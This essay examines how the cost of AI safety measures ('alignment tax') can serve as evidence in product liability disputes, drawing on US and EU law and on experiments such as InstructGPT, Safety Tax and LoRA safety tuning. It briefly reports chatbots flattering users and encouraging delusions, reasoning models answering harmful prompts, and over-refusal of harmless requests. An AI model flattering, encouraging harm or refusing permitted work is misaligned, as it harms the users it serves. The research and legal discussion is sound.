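# Measuring the Cost of Safer AI Models as Evidence That Alternatives Were Feasible

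## What it means to claim that a safer model was feasible

When an AI model contributes to an injury, critics often say that its developer could have released a safer version that did the same job. This claim is harder to check than a claim about the released model, because it concerns a model that the developer did not release and that often nobody ever built. Researchers can help by building or modifying a second version, testing both, and reporting how much safer the second one is and what a developer would give up to get that extra safety. Courts have heard this kind of argument for decades about cars, lawn mowers and construction machinery, and legislators in the United States and Europe are now applying the same ideas to AI.

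One such dispute, *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, reached the Supreme Court of California (Tobriner, 1978). In August 1970, Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground in Santa Cruz. The load seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. Barker said the maker should have fitted outriggers, arms that extend to the ground and steady the machine. The maker said the loader did not need them. Families who sue chatbot companies today make an argument similar to Barker's, as Adam Raine's parents did in their 2025 complaint against OpenAI.

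### The five parts of the claim

A *model variant* is a version of a model that differs from another in a known way, such as its training data, fine-tuning, settings or added filters. The *baseline* is the model against which the variant is compared, usually the one that the developer released. To say that a safer model was feasible is to say five things about a variant:

1. **Availability.** It existed, or the developer could have built it, by the date of release.
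2. **Risk reduction.** It lowers the risk in question.
3. **Preserved benefits.** It keeps the benefits of the baseline within a stated margin.
4. **Acceptable cost.** The developer could have adopted it at a price worth paying.
5. **Prevention.** It would probably have prevented this particular harm.

A variant can satisfy four of these conditions and still fail as an alternative. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request is useless, even though it is available, cheap and very safe, and would have prevented almost any harm a chatbot can do.

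Experiments can partly establish whether a safer design was available. In the loader case, cranes and some high-lift loaders already had outriggers. The maker's expert said that no competing loader of similar height had them, but conceded that a competitor offered them as an option on a machine that reached 40 feet instead of 32. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence could be a competitor's product, a version that the developer tested and shelved, or a variant built later using only the data, methods and computing power that existed at the time of release. Successfully building the variant later shows that it was possible, but not that a competent developer would have known to try it, because the person rebuilding it knows which of many candidate methods worked. Showing what a developer would have known requires documents and testimony from the period.

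Risk reduction is the part best suited to measurement, because an evaluator can give both models the same prompts and count the harmful replies. But a design change can lower one risk and raise another. Barker also argued that the machine should have had a seat belt and a roll bar so that he could have stayed in the cab, and the maker's experts answered that a belt would have made it harder to get out in an emergency. Tobriner cited an earlier case in which moving a car's fuel tank from a vulnerable place might have prevented the explosion but caused more injuries in more common kinds of crash. Similarly, if a developer trains a chatbot to end any conversation about suicide, it will produce fewer dangerous replies on that subject, but it may also cut off a person who would have accepted a crisis line number. An evaluator who counts only the dangerous replies will miss that second harm.

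An evaluator can measure how much benefit a safer version loses, but someone has to choose the margin, meaning the loss that is small enough to ignore. Someone also has to decide what kind of product is under discussion. The maker's expert in *Barker* said that outriggers would have given the loader the abilities of a crane, and that an experienced user should know a loader was no substitute for one. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) distinguish a *marginal* comparison, which looks for a safer, cost-effective version within the same broad category of product, from an *aggregative* one, which weighs the risks of the whole category against its usefulness. They report that American courts have never imposed liability on the aggregative basis. A claimant who argues that companion chatbots should not exist is therefore not claiming that a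 safer one was feasible. Benchmarks cannot settle whether a companion chatbot that declines romantic role-play still belongs to the same category of product.

Acceptable cost can be written as an inequality. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the main American statement of the rule, say that they wanted to capture the judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. On that formula a person is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Adapted to a choice between two models, the variant is worth adopting when

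*C* + *V* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *C* is the extra cost of building and running the variant, *V* is the value of the benefits that users lose, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of harm with the baseline and with the variant. Experiments can supply *C* fairly well. They supply the two probabilities only per test prompt, and turning those into harm among real users takes usage data that the developer usually holds. As for *V* and *L*, a test score can show how many harmless requests the variant refuses, but it contains no exchange rate between a refused homework question and a death.

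Prevention concerns a single event, whereas an experiment yields rates over many. A short calculation connects them. Let *r*₀ be the share of relevant conversations in which the baseline fails, and *r*₁ the share in which the variant fails. The conversations in which both fail cannot make up more than *r*₁ of the total. So, among the conversations in which the baseline failed, the variant would have avoided the failure in at least

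(*r*₀ − *r*₁) / *r*₀.

Suppose the baseline fails in 40 of 1,000 test conversations and the variant fails in 10. The variant would then have avoided at least 30 of the baseline's 40 failures, or 75%. American civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, so a variant that cuts the failure rate by more than half appears to meet that standard. A cut of one fifth does not settle whether the variant would probably have avoided a given failure.

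The calculation assumes that the harmful conversation resembles the test conversations, but the injured person may have talked to the model for months, or rephrased a request until it worked. The injury might also have happened even if the model had withheld its reply. The loader's maker suggested that the lumber fell only after Barker had jumped, when the machine rolled backwards because he had not set the hand brake. If so, outriggers would probably have made no difference. Proving causation requires the facts of the case (logs, witnesses, medical evidence) as well as the failure rates.

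### Where a variant can differ

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers build a model in stages, and they can make a safer choice at any stage.

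In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer gathers a collection of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including dangerous kinds. The main safety choice at this stage is what text to leave out. For example, a developer might remove documents about making pathogens so that the model never learns much about them. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so few people outside the major laboratories can build a variant that differs at this stage.

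In *fine-tuning*, the developer keeps adjusting the same weights on smaller and more carefully chosen material. This includes example conversations and comparisons, in which people or other models pick the better of two replies and the developer trains the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training favours whatever scored well. Much of what users think of as a model's character comes from this stage, including what it refuses, how it answers someone in distress and how readily it agrees with a bad idea. A developer can change the examples, the instructions to the raters or the scoring. Laboratories also save many intermediate versions during training, so a developer accused of ignoring a safer variant may have one in storage, along with its test results.

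The other parts of the product work around the finished model without changing its weights. A *system prompt* gives the model standing instructions that users normally do not see. *Filters*, which are often smaller models, score the user's message or the draft reply and block anything above a threshold. The developer can also require age checks, limit session length or alert human staff. Engineers can add or remove most of these quickly, though a filter adds some computation to every request it checks and will block some harmless ones.

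The stage of development at which a safety measure is applied matters for two parts of the claim. Availability is easiest to show for a filter, which a developer could have added shortly before release, and hardest for a change to pretraining, which the developer would have had to decide on many months earlier. The difference is also easier to measure cleanly for a filter, because it can be switched off without changing anything else, whereas changing the pretraining data changes the model that all later work builds on, so a fair comparison means repeating the fine-tuning too.

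The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill on liability for AI products, already treats these stages as design choices. It defines the "design" of an AI system to include the selection of training data as well as "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning". The definition also includes unexpected skills or behaviours that result from the usual development process, so a developer could not argue that a harmful behaviour was outside the design just because nobody intended it.

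### The legal tests

American product liability law is mostly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, summarises that law and tries to systematise it. It binds only the courts that have adopted it. Under section 2, a product is judged as of "the time of sale or distribution" (as quoted in an NYU Law course outline). Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

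Comment f to the section gives an open-ended list of factors that may count in deciding whether the alternative was reasonable. They include the size and probability of the foreseeable risks, the warnings that came with the product, and what consumers expected of it, including expectations that the maker's marketing created. They also include the alternative's effects on production costs, the range of consumer choice, and the product's lifespan, maintenance, repair and appearance.

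Under the comment, a claimant need not build a prototype if a qualified expert can reasonably support the conclusion that the alternative was practical at the time of sale. The comment also allows a similar product already on the market to serve as the alternative. An alternative does not qualify, however, if it would have prevented the harm but introduced other dangers at least as great. For AI models, this means a claimant may point to a competitor's model instead of training a new one, but must be ready for questions about every risk that the competitor's model handles worse.

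In New Jersey, a maker wins by proving that no practical and feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. Even if such an alternative existed, the jury must still decide, under the New Jersey Courts' model instructions, whether it was reasonable and whether the product was unsafe without it.

Scholars disagree about how widely American courts follow section 2(b). Twerski and Henderson, the reporters who wrote the section, reviewed its reception ten years later. They say that in the overwhelming majority of jurisdictions, design claims reach a jury only when the claimant offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, says that this "especially demanding" test has not been widely adopted, and that most courts use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs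 the good features of a design against the bad. They differ partly because they are counting different things. A court may not formally require an alternative design but still, in practice, dismiss claimants who have none to offer, and Twerski and Henderson emphasise this practice. The difference is modest for anyone planning a measurement, because it is difficult to argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits without comparing it to something.

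California's rule differs more sharply. Barker lost at trial by ten jurors to two, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly. The court did not find the loader defective, but it set out two ways to prove a design defect. A claimant can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what harm it would have done to the product and to consumers. Tobriner explained that the burden shifts to the maker because the feasibility and cost of alternatives are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer".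 California's standard jury instructions, as Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* reproduces them, still use both tests, and a maker can pass one and fail the other.

The AI LEAD Act would bring the Restatement's approach into federal law. Under section 101(b), a claimant who alleges defective design would have to prove that, "at the time of sale or distribution", the developer could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design. That date is hard to apply to a model used over the internet, because the developer may replace it several times a year. The sensible baseline is the version that answered the injured person, which may no longer be running.

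The bill also gives claimants some ways around the requirement:

- If a court finds the design "manifestly unreasonable", the claimant need not prove any alternative.
- A court may infer a defect without proof of a specific one, when the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not come solely from other causes.
- If the product breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation, it counts as defective with respect to the risks which that rule addresses.
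- The bill has a separate route of strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", and it does not expressly attach the alternative-design requirement to that route.

Lanphear, a defence lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, doubts that the inference from circumstances will transfer easily from exploding bottles to AI, because what "ordinarily" happens with a large model depends on its training data, its guardrails, its setting and the prompt. This is a good objection, and it also supports measurement, because someone who has run the model thousands of times can say what it ordinarily does. Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass as written. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it was referred to the Judiciary Committee that day. BillTrack50 still listed the referral as the last action in mid-2026, although PolicyRisk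 records that Senators Welch and King joined as cosponsors in March 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not enact it before the session ends in January 2027.

Other American proposals have followed. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

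The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and calls a product defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant does not have to produce an alternative design, though evidence of one may help to show what people were entitled to expect. The existence of a better product, whether earlier or later, is not enough by itself to make a product defective. If the maker keeps control of a product after selling it, as the developer of an online model does, the relevant moment for judging whether it is defective can be later than the sale. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so models released before then stay under the older law.

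The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence it holds. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* calls this power the directive's most significant innovation. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant may rebut either presumption.

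The European Commission withdrew its plan for a separate AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps this left. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October 2026 that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

### Who loses when nobody has measured

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on ratings that reward agreeable replies, and the chatbot then encourages a user's delusion, with serious consequences. The user's family says the developer should have left those ratings out. Nobody has trained the model without them, so nobody knows how much safer or less useful it would have been.

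Under section 2(b), the family has to show that a safer model was feasible, so the missing experiment weakens their case. They do not have the weights or the training data. American claimants can demand documents that the developer already holds, but they generally cannot make it train a new model. They would have to rely on an expert's opinion, a competitor's less agreeable chatbot, or experiments with smaller models that anyone can download. If the judge finds this evidence insufficient, the case ends before a jury hears it. Defence lawyers count on this difficulty. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) lists feasible alternative design among the traditional principles that still limit claims against chatbot companies.

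In California, the missing experiment hurts the developer. Once the family has shown that the agreeable design caused the injury, the developer has to persuade the jury that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and without the experiment it has little evidence beyond its own assertions. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer loses. The EU directive falls in between. The family carries the burden of proof but can ask for whatever results the developer has. A disclosure order covers evidence in the defendant's possession, so if nobody ran the experiment, the family would have to argue that the model's complexity entitles them to a presumption.

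These rules also affect which experiments take place. If the claimant carries the burden, a developer that compares its model with a safer variant may create evidence for the claimant, while one that never does so creates no record that anyone could demand. Sharkey is more hopeful, arguing that product liability is "information-forcing" because the threat of suits pushes makers to test. At least one court has held that a maker must test its design adequately in order to weigh the risks against the benefits. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether courts treat the failure to run a comparison as a fault in itself. The AI LEAD Act gives some support for doing so, since its definition of design includes testing and auditing. A developer that skipped an obvious test could therefore face a claim that it had designed the product carelessly.

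Even when the developer bears the burden on risks and benefits, the claimant must still prove causation. California's rule is easier on the family, who must connect the injury to the developer's chosen design but need not prove that a particular variant would have prevented it. Under section 2(b) they must prove that too, so the failure rates of the two models become part of their own case.

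## What safety costs and in which units it is measured

Researchers call whatever a developer loses or spends in making a model safer the *alignment tax*, or safety tax. It bears on two of the five parts of a feasibility claim, preserved benefits and acceptable cost. In its simplest form it is the difference between two test scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it this way, with a pretrained model as the baseline. The general form is

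tax = *S*(baseline) − *S*(variant)

where *S* is the score on a fixed suite of tests of general ability. If the baseline scores 80 and the safer variant 77, the tax is 3 points. If the variant scores higher, the tax is negative. Some definitions rule that out: *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, counts any improvement as a tax of zero.

### How the baseline changes the answer

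The best-known early measurements come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how a team at OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team started from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the team used reinforcement learning to favour the kind they ranked highly. The aim was mostly to make the model follow instructions, but also to make it truthful and harmless.

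Users liked the result, but scores on several public tests fell. The team repaired some of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the last stage. These are the scores of the largest models, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Example answers only | Human feedback | Human feedback plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
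| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The repair worked well on three of the tests and hardly at all on DROP, but these results depend on how the tests are run. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the repaired model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within 2 points of it on DROP.

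The measured tax on reading comprehension depends on the baseline. The final model scored 4.45 points lower than GPT-3 but 2.18 points higher than the model trained only on example answers. If OpenAI had already released the unrepaired version and someone had used it as the baseline, the same final model would have shown a gain of 16.17 points.

A raw pretrained model is a poor baseline for measuring the cost of safety because it barely follows instructions. Any variant that follows them will seem more useful, and that gain can hide a loss from excessive caution. A *helpful-only* model, which its developer trains to follow instructions but not to refuse, is a better baseline because it differs from the finished model mainly in safety training. The previous release is also a flawed baseline because the new model usually has better data and more computing power, so it can outperform the old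 one even if a safety measure has reduced its performance.

In a dispute about feasibility, the usual baseline is the released model. That model already has some safety measures, so the relevant cost is that of the additional ones. A developer that quotes the total cost of safety, measured from a helpful-only model, overstates the cost of the change the claimant asks for.

### Performance, development and time

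A score difference doesn't include the work of making the safer variant. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the money and effort spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is safe enough to release.

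InstructGPT gives a rough idea of how much safety work adds to development cost and time. Training the final version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike guesses that the whole development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's, which suggests that most of the money went on people and infrastructure. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, the team could do it in about three because it could reuse the data and code. A developer releasing its tenth model therefore cannot cite the delay to its first, unless the old method has stopped working, which Leike expects to happen once models do tasks that people struggle to check.

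### What users lose

Benchmark points are the most common unit, and they measure a real loss to users if the benchmark resembles what users do. But equal drops in points are not equivalent, since a fall from 95 to 90 doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 55 to 50 raises it by about a ninth. An average across tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that one preference-training recipe left a text-extraction task within 5 points of its starting score and made a formatting task slightly worse, but severely damaged a routing task. A customer who needed only extraction would have seen little loss in performance.

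*Over-refusal*, a model's refusal of harmless requests, is a loss that tests of mathematics or science may miss entirely. It is usually measured as the share of harmless requests refused. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a broader measure, the loss of usefulness on harmless requests, which can also pick up vague or evasive answers. The paper compares each aligned model with an unaligned one in the same language, so that a model's weak Korean, for example, is not counted as a loss caused by safety. A developer that measures over-refusal only in English may miss a larger loss in other languages. Users also lose time if a safety check slows each reply.

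User preference is harder to classify. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, so on that measure the alignment tax was strongly negative. Preference ratings capture clarity and tone, which benchmarks mostly don't measure, but they can also reward the behaviour a claimant complains about. If users rate a chatbot highly because it flatters them, a less flattering version will lose in a preference test, and the result will look like a lost benefit. Asking users again a month later, or asking experts whether the answers were good for the users, would help to separate real benefits from the appeal of flattery.

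### Turning a loss into compute

Points on different tests cannot be added together or compared with a budget. One solution is to express the drop in scores from a safety measure as a *compute-equivalent cost*, which is the share of the training computation that a developer would have to waste to cause the same drop.

Suppose a developer trains its ordinary model three times, with 25, 50 and 100 units of compute, and the results score 64, 68 and 72 on a benchmark. Each doubling of compute is worth 4 points. A safer variant, trained with the full 100 units, scores 71. It is 1 point short, which is a quarter of a doubling, so the ordinary recipe would have reached 71 with

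100 × 2^(−1/4) ≈ 84 units.

The safety measure reduced performance as much as removing 16 of the 100 units of training compute would have, so its compute-equivalent cost is 16%. If the run cost $50 million, that is $8 million worth of training. To regain the lost point, the developer would need about 119 units, assuming the safer variant improves with compute as quickly as the ordinary model.

Small errors in measuring the drop in score can change the estimated cost a lot. If the true drop were between 0 and 2 points, the cost would be between 0 and 29%. And if scores were so close to the benchmark's ceiling that doubling compute raised them by only 1 point, the same 1-point drop would mean a cost of 50%. Researchers therefore often use the model's error in predicting text, which changes more smoothly than a test score. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) fits a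 line to the baseline's errors at different compute budgets and uses it to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match the variant's error. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that a method for removing biology knowledge from a small model slowed its learning of general knowledge by 6%.

The conversion puts a number on the loss, but it does not show which abilities users lost. If a safety measure deliberately removes a narrow skill, a larger training run with the same measure may not restore that skill.

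### What only the seller loses

Running cost falls on the seller first. Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra computing the safer model needs, each time someone uses it, to bring its answers back up to the old standard. If the model always has to write two drafts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four drafts for a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but by his own definition it should be 30%, since the model would have written the first draft anyway. These costs belong in a feasibility argument even though the seller pays them, because American courts may weigh production cost among other factors, and users are likely to pay some of it through higher prices.

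A fall in return visits or revenue is a loss to the company, but users may lose little or nothing. If someone goes to bed instead of talking to a chatbot until three in the morning, the company records less use, but the user may be no worse off. If a customer moves to an equally good rival, the seller loses a subscription, while the customer only has the trouble of switching. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that a business might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, "which is not necessarily what end-users want".

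A fall in visits can still suggest that the product got worse. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses, and competitors with fewer measures became more popular. Leike cites this as an example of a performance tax but warns that the products also differed in other ways. A fall in visits should count as a loss to users only if someone shows what they could no longer do. Otherwise, it is a commercial consideration that may explain why a developer rejected a safer variant but does not show that users needed the riskier one.

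### Two safety datasets at very different prices

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a developer adds safety training to a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The main model tested, s1.1-32B, is an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, with further training on worked solutions. That training had made it much better at hard problems and much more willing to answer harmful questions.

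The team fine-tuned it on one of two sets of 1,000 examples, going through the set five times. Both sets pair harmful requests with refusals. In DirectRefusal, which the team built, the model's chain of thought is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, which another group had published, the model reasons at length about why the request is a problem. Training on eight high-end chips took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, so the development tax in computing was trivial.

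The team measured safety by giving each model 1,000 harmful prompts and having a moderation model judge the answers. It measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500).

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7% | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 |
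| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.91 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from. SafeChain roughly halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.09 points. The SafeChain version still scored more than 15 points above the ordinary model, so whether it shows a loss or a gain depends on the baseline.

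These averages are rough. AIME24 counts for a third of the average but has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss on it amounts to three problems. The safety score also has a problem, because the experiment did not measure over-refusal. In the team's example, a user asks what the "f word" is in Spanish and a refusal is treated as the safe answer, though a language student might call that over-refusal.

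DirectRefusal had a similar effect on two other reasoning models built on the same ordinary model, lowering each one's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain's effects were less predictable. It lowered DeepSeek32B's score by 1 point and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain made LIMO32B worse on both measures, so nobody should cite that 8-point loss as capability given up for safety.

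The SafeChain version of s1.1-32B still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts, so the main results do not show that SafeChain reaches the same level of safety with less loss of usefulness. On these figures, both versions of the model are on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of variants that no other known variant beats on safety or usefulness without being worse on the other. A fair comparison of how much usefulness each method loses has to hold safety fixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) includes this condition in its definition, which measures the capability lost when a model is brought to a stated safety target.

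### What one cheap variant proves

The *necessary* cost of a given level of safety is the smallest tax among all the variants that reach it, including those that nobody has built. If someone builds a variant that reaches the level and loses 2 points, the necessary cost is at most 2 points. A variant that loses 30 points gives a much less informative upper bound of 30. It doesn't give a lower bound, because another variant may reach the same level and lose less.

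Later experiments with the same kind of data show how much the upper limit on the capability lost to safety training can fall. A developer that read Huang and colleagues' results in March 2025 could have sincerely reported that near-complete refusal of harmful requests lowers reasoning scores by about 31 points. In July, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three other reasoning models on DirectRefusal using LoRA, a method that was already several years old. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, its smallest version trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The models became about as safe as with full training and kept most of their reasoning ability, with slight losses on some tests and gains on others.

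Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that reasoning suffered because the model was trained on text unlike its own, so they had it rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With DirectRefusal, the average reasoning score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 57.8 to 48.7 with the rephrased examples and to 18.5 with the originals. Safety was slightly lower with the rephrased examples, at 96.3% against 99.5%. The R1-ACT dataset gives a cleaner comparison, because average safety was 98.4% with either wording. Reasoning fell by 36.7 points with the original wording and 15.5 with the rephrased version, so unsuitable wording accounted for more than half of the loss.

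Some of the literature nevertheless treats the loss as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Experiments that find a loss cannot establish that it is inevitable, however many there are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, more cautiously concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues list poor data selection, badly set refusal thresholds and optimiser settings among the possible causes of the tax, and a developer can change all of these.

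The asymmetry helps claimants, but a ceiling applies only to the model, safety level and abilities tested. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on a small model without reasoning training. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with a third dataset, STAR-1, rephrasing raised the average reasoning score but lowered the score on one of the four tests, a broad exam called MMLU-Pro, from 11.0 to 7.6. Canale cites earlier work in which models below about 10 billion parameters lost some ability when trained on human feedback, while models of 13 and 52 billion improved, so experiments on small open models may overstate the loss for a large commercial one. Showing that nothing was lost also requires enough test questions to detect a loss.

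Results that show a high cost are still useful to a developer, but for a narrower purpose. If several competent teams tried to make a model safer before its release and all incurred high costs, that suggests that no low-cost method was known at the time, even if someone found one a year later.

### Whether a theory could set a floor

To show that a large safety cost was unavoidable, a developer would need an argument that covers every possible variant of the model. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers the beginnings of one. A model represents each input as a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer, and that each capability has its own direction. Safety training moves the point by at most *B*.

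If the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction, the developer can move along it without affecting any capability. If they overlap, some of the movement changes capabilities too. Young's tax rate, τ, measures the overlap: it is the squared length of the shadow that a safety arrow of length 1 casts on the space of capabilities. It runs from 0 to 1, and the largest safety gain available with no change in capability is

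*B* × √(1 − τ).

With τ = 0.36, a developer could still get 80% of the maximum safety gain for free. For one capability at an angle α to safety, Young derives the whole Pareto frontier:

safety gain = *c* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *c*²)

where *c* is the change in capability. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the formula, that is true only if the two directions are opposed. If they coincide, safety and capability rise together. Squaring removes the sign, so τ shows how closely the two are tied but not whether the tie is harmful.

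Young splits the tax rate into two parts. One comes from crowding, which happens because a model has to fit many features into limited space, so unrelated ones overlap a little. This part shrinks in larger models, and 40 unrelated capabilities in 4,000 dimensions would add only about 0.01 to τ. The other part is *irreducible* because it comes from the subject itself. Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing may draw on the same skill of modelling a reader, and that useful and dangerous chemistry may rest on the same knowledge. To tell the parts apart, Young proposes that future work measure the tax rate for each task in models of increasing size. The overlap was crowding if the rate falls towards zero, and at least partly irreducible if it levels off above zero.

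Even a clear plateau would not prove that a safer model was infeasible. As long as τ is below 1, a model can gain up to *B* × √(1 − τ) of safety without losing capability, so the developer would also have to show that the safety needed was more than that. But *B* depends on how far the developer allows training to change the model, and the theory holds only for small changes. The theory also assumes that models encode safety and capability as straight directions, and it describes average behaviour, not behaviour under a determined attack. It takes the safety direction as given, although a direction that makes a model refuse chemistry questions may not be the one that prevents poisonings. A filter outside the model does not change the model, so a floor derived this way would not apply to it.

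The theory may be more useful to claimants. Young argues that developers could measure the overlap before safety training begins. If a developer had done so and found it close to zero, it would have had reason at the time to expect that a safer variant would lose little capability.

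## Training the same model with and without a safety measure

The most direct way to find out how much usefulness a model loses to a safety measure is to train it twice, once with the measure and once without it, and change nothing else. Researchers call this a *safety ablation*. Any difference in the two models' behaviour that is too large to be chance then comes from the measure. A comparison between two companies' products cannot support that conclusion, because the companies' data, computing power and fine-tuning also differ. Evaluators can test both models from an ablation for harmful answers as well as useful ones, and so compare the measure's safety benefit with the loss of usefulness.

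### What has to stay the same

Both models need the same architecture, meaning the same number and arrangement of weights, because a larger model usually scores higher regardless of its safety training.

The amount of training text is harder to keep equal when the measure removes some of it. If the developer trains the variant on what is left, the variant may score lower just because it trained on less text. If the developer replaces the removed text with other text, both models train on the same number of tokens, but the variant gets extra training on whatever the replacement covers. The second design suits a developer that has good text to spare, and otherwise the first is more suitable.

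The order of training data also matters, because text used late in training can affect a model more than text used early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI behaviour to a model's training data. Adding documents only near the end changed the model's behaviour, measured before fine-tuning, at least as much as spreading about ten times as many through all of training.

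Both models should then go through the same fine-tuning before the evaluator tests them, because fine-tuning can reverse the difference between them. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about misbehaving AI. Before fine-tuning, it chose the harmful option in 51% of test questions, compared with 45% for the baseline. After identical fine-tuning, it chose the harmful option less often than the baseline did.

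Differences in tuning effort can distort the comparison and are easy to overlook. Before a large training run, a team tries out many settings, such as how much each batch of text can change the weights. If the team tunes those settings for the baseline and reuses them for the variant, the variant may look worse than it would with its own tuning. If the team builds thirty variants and reports only the best one, that variant will look better than a developer could have expected in advance.

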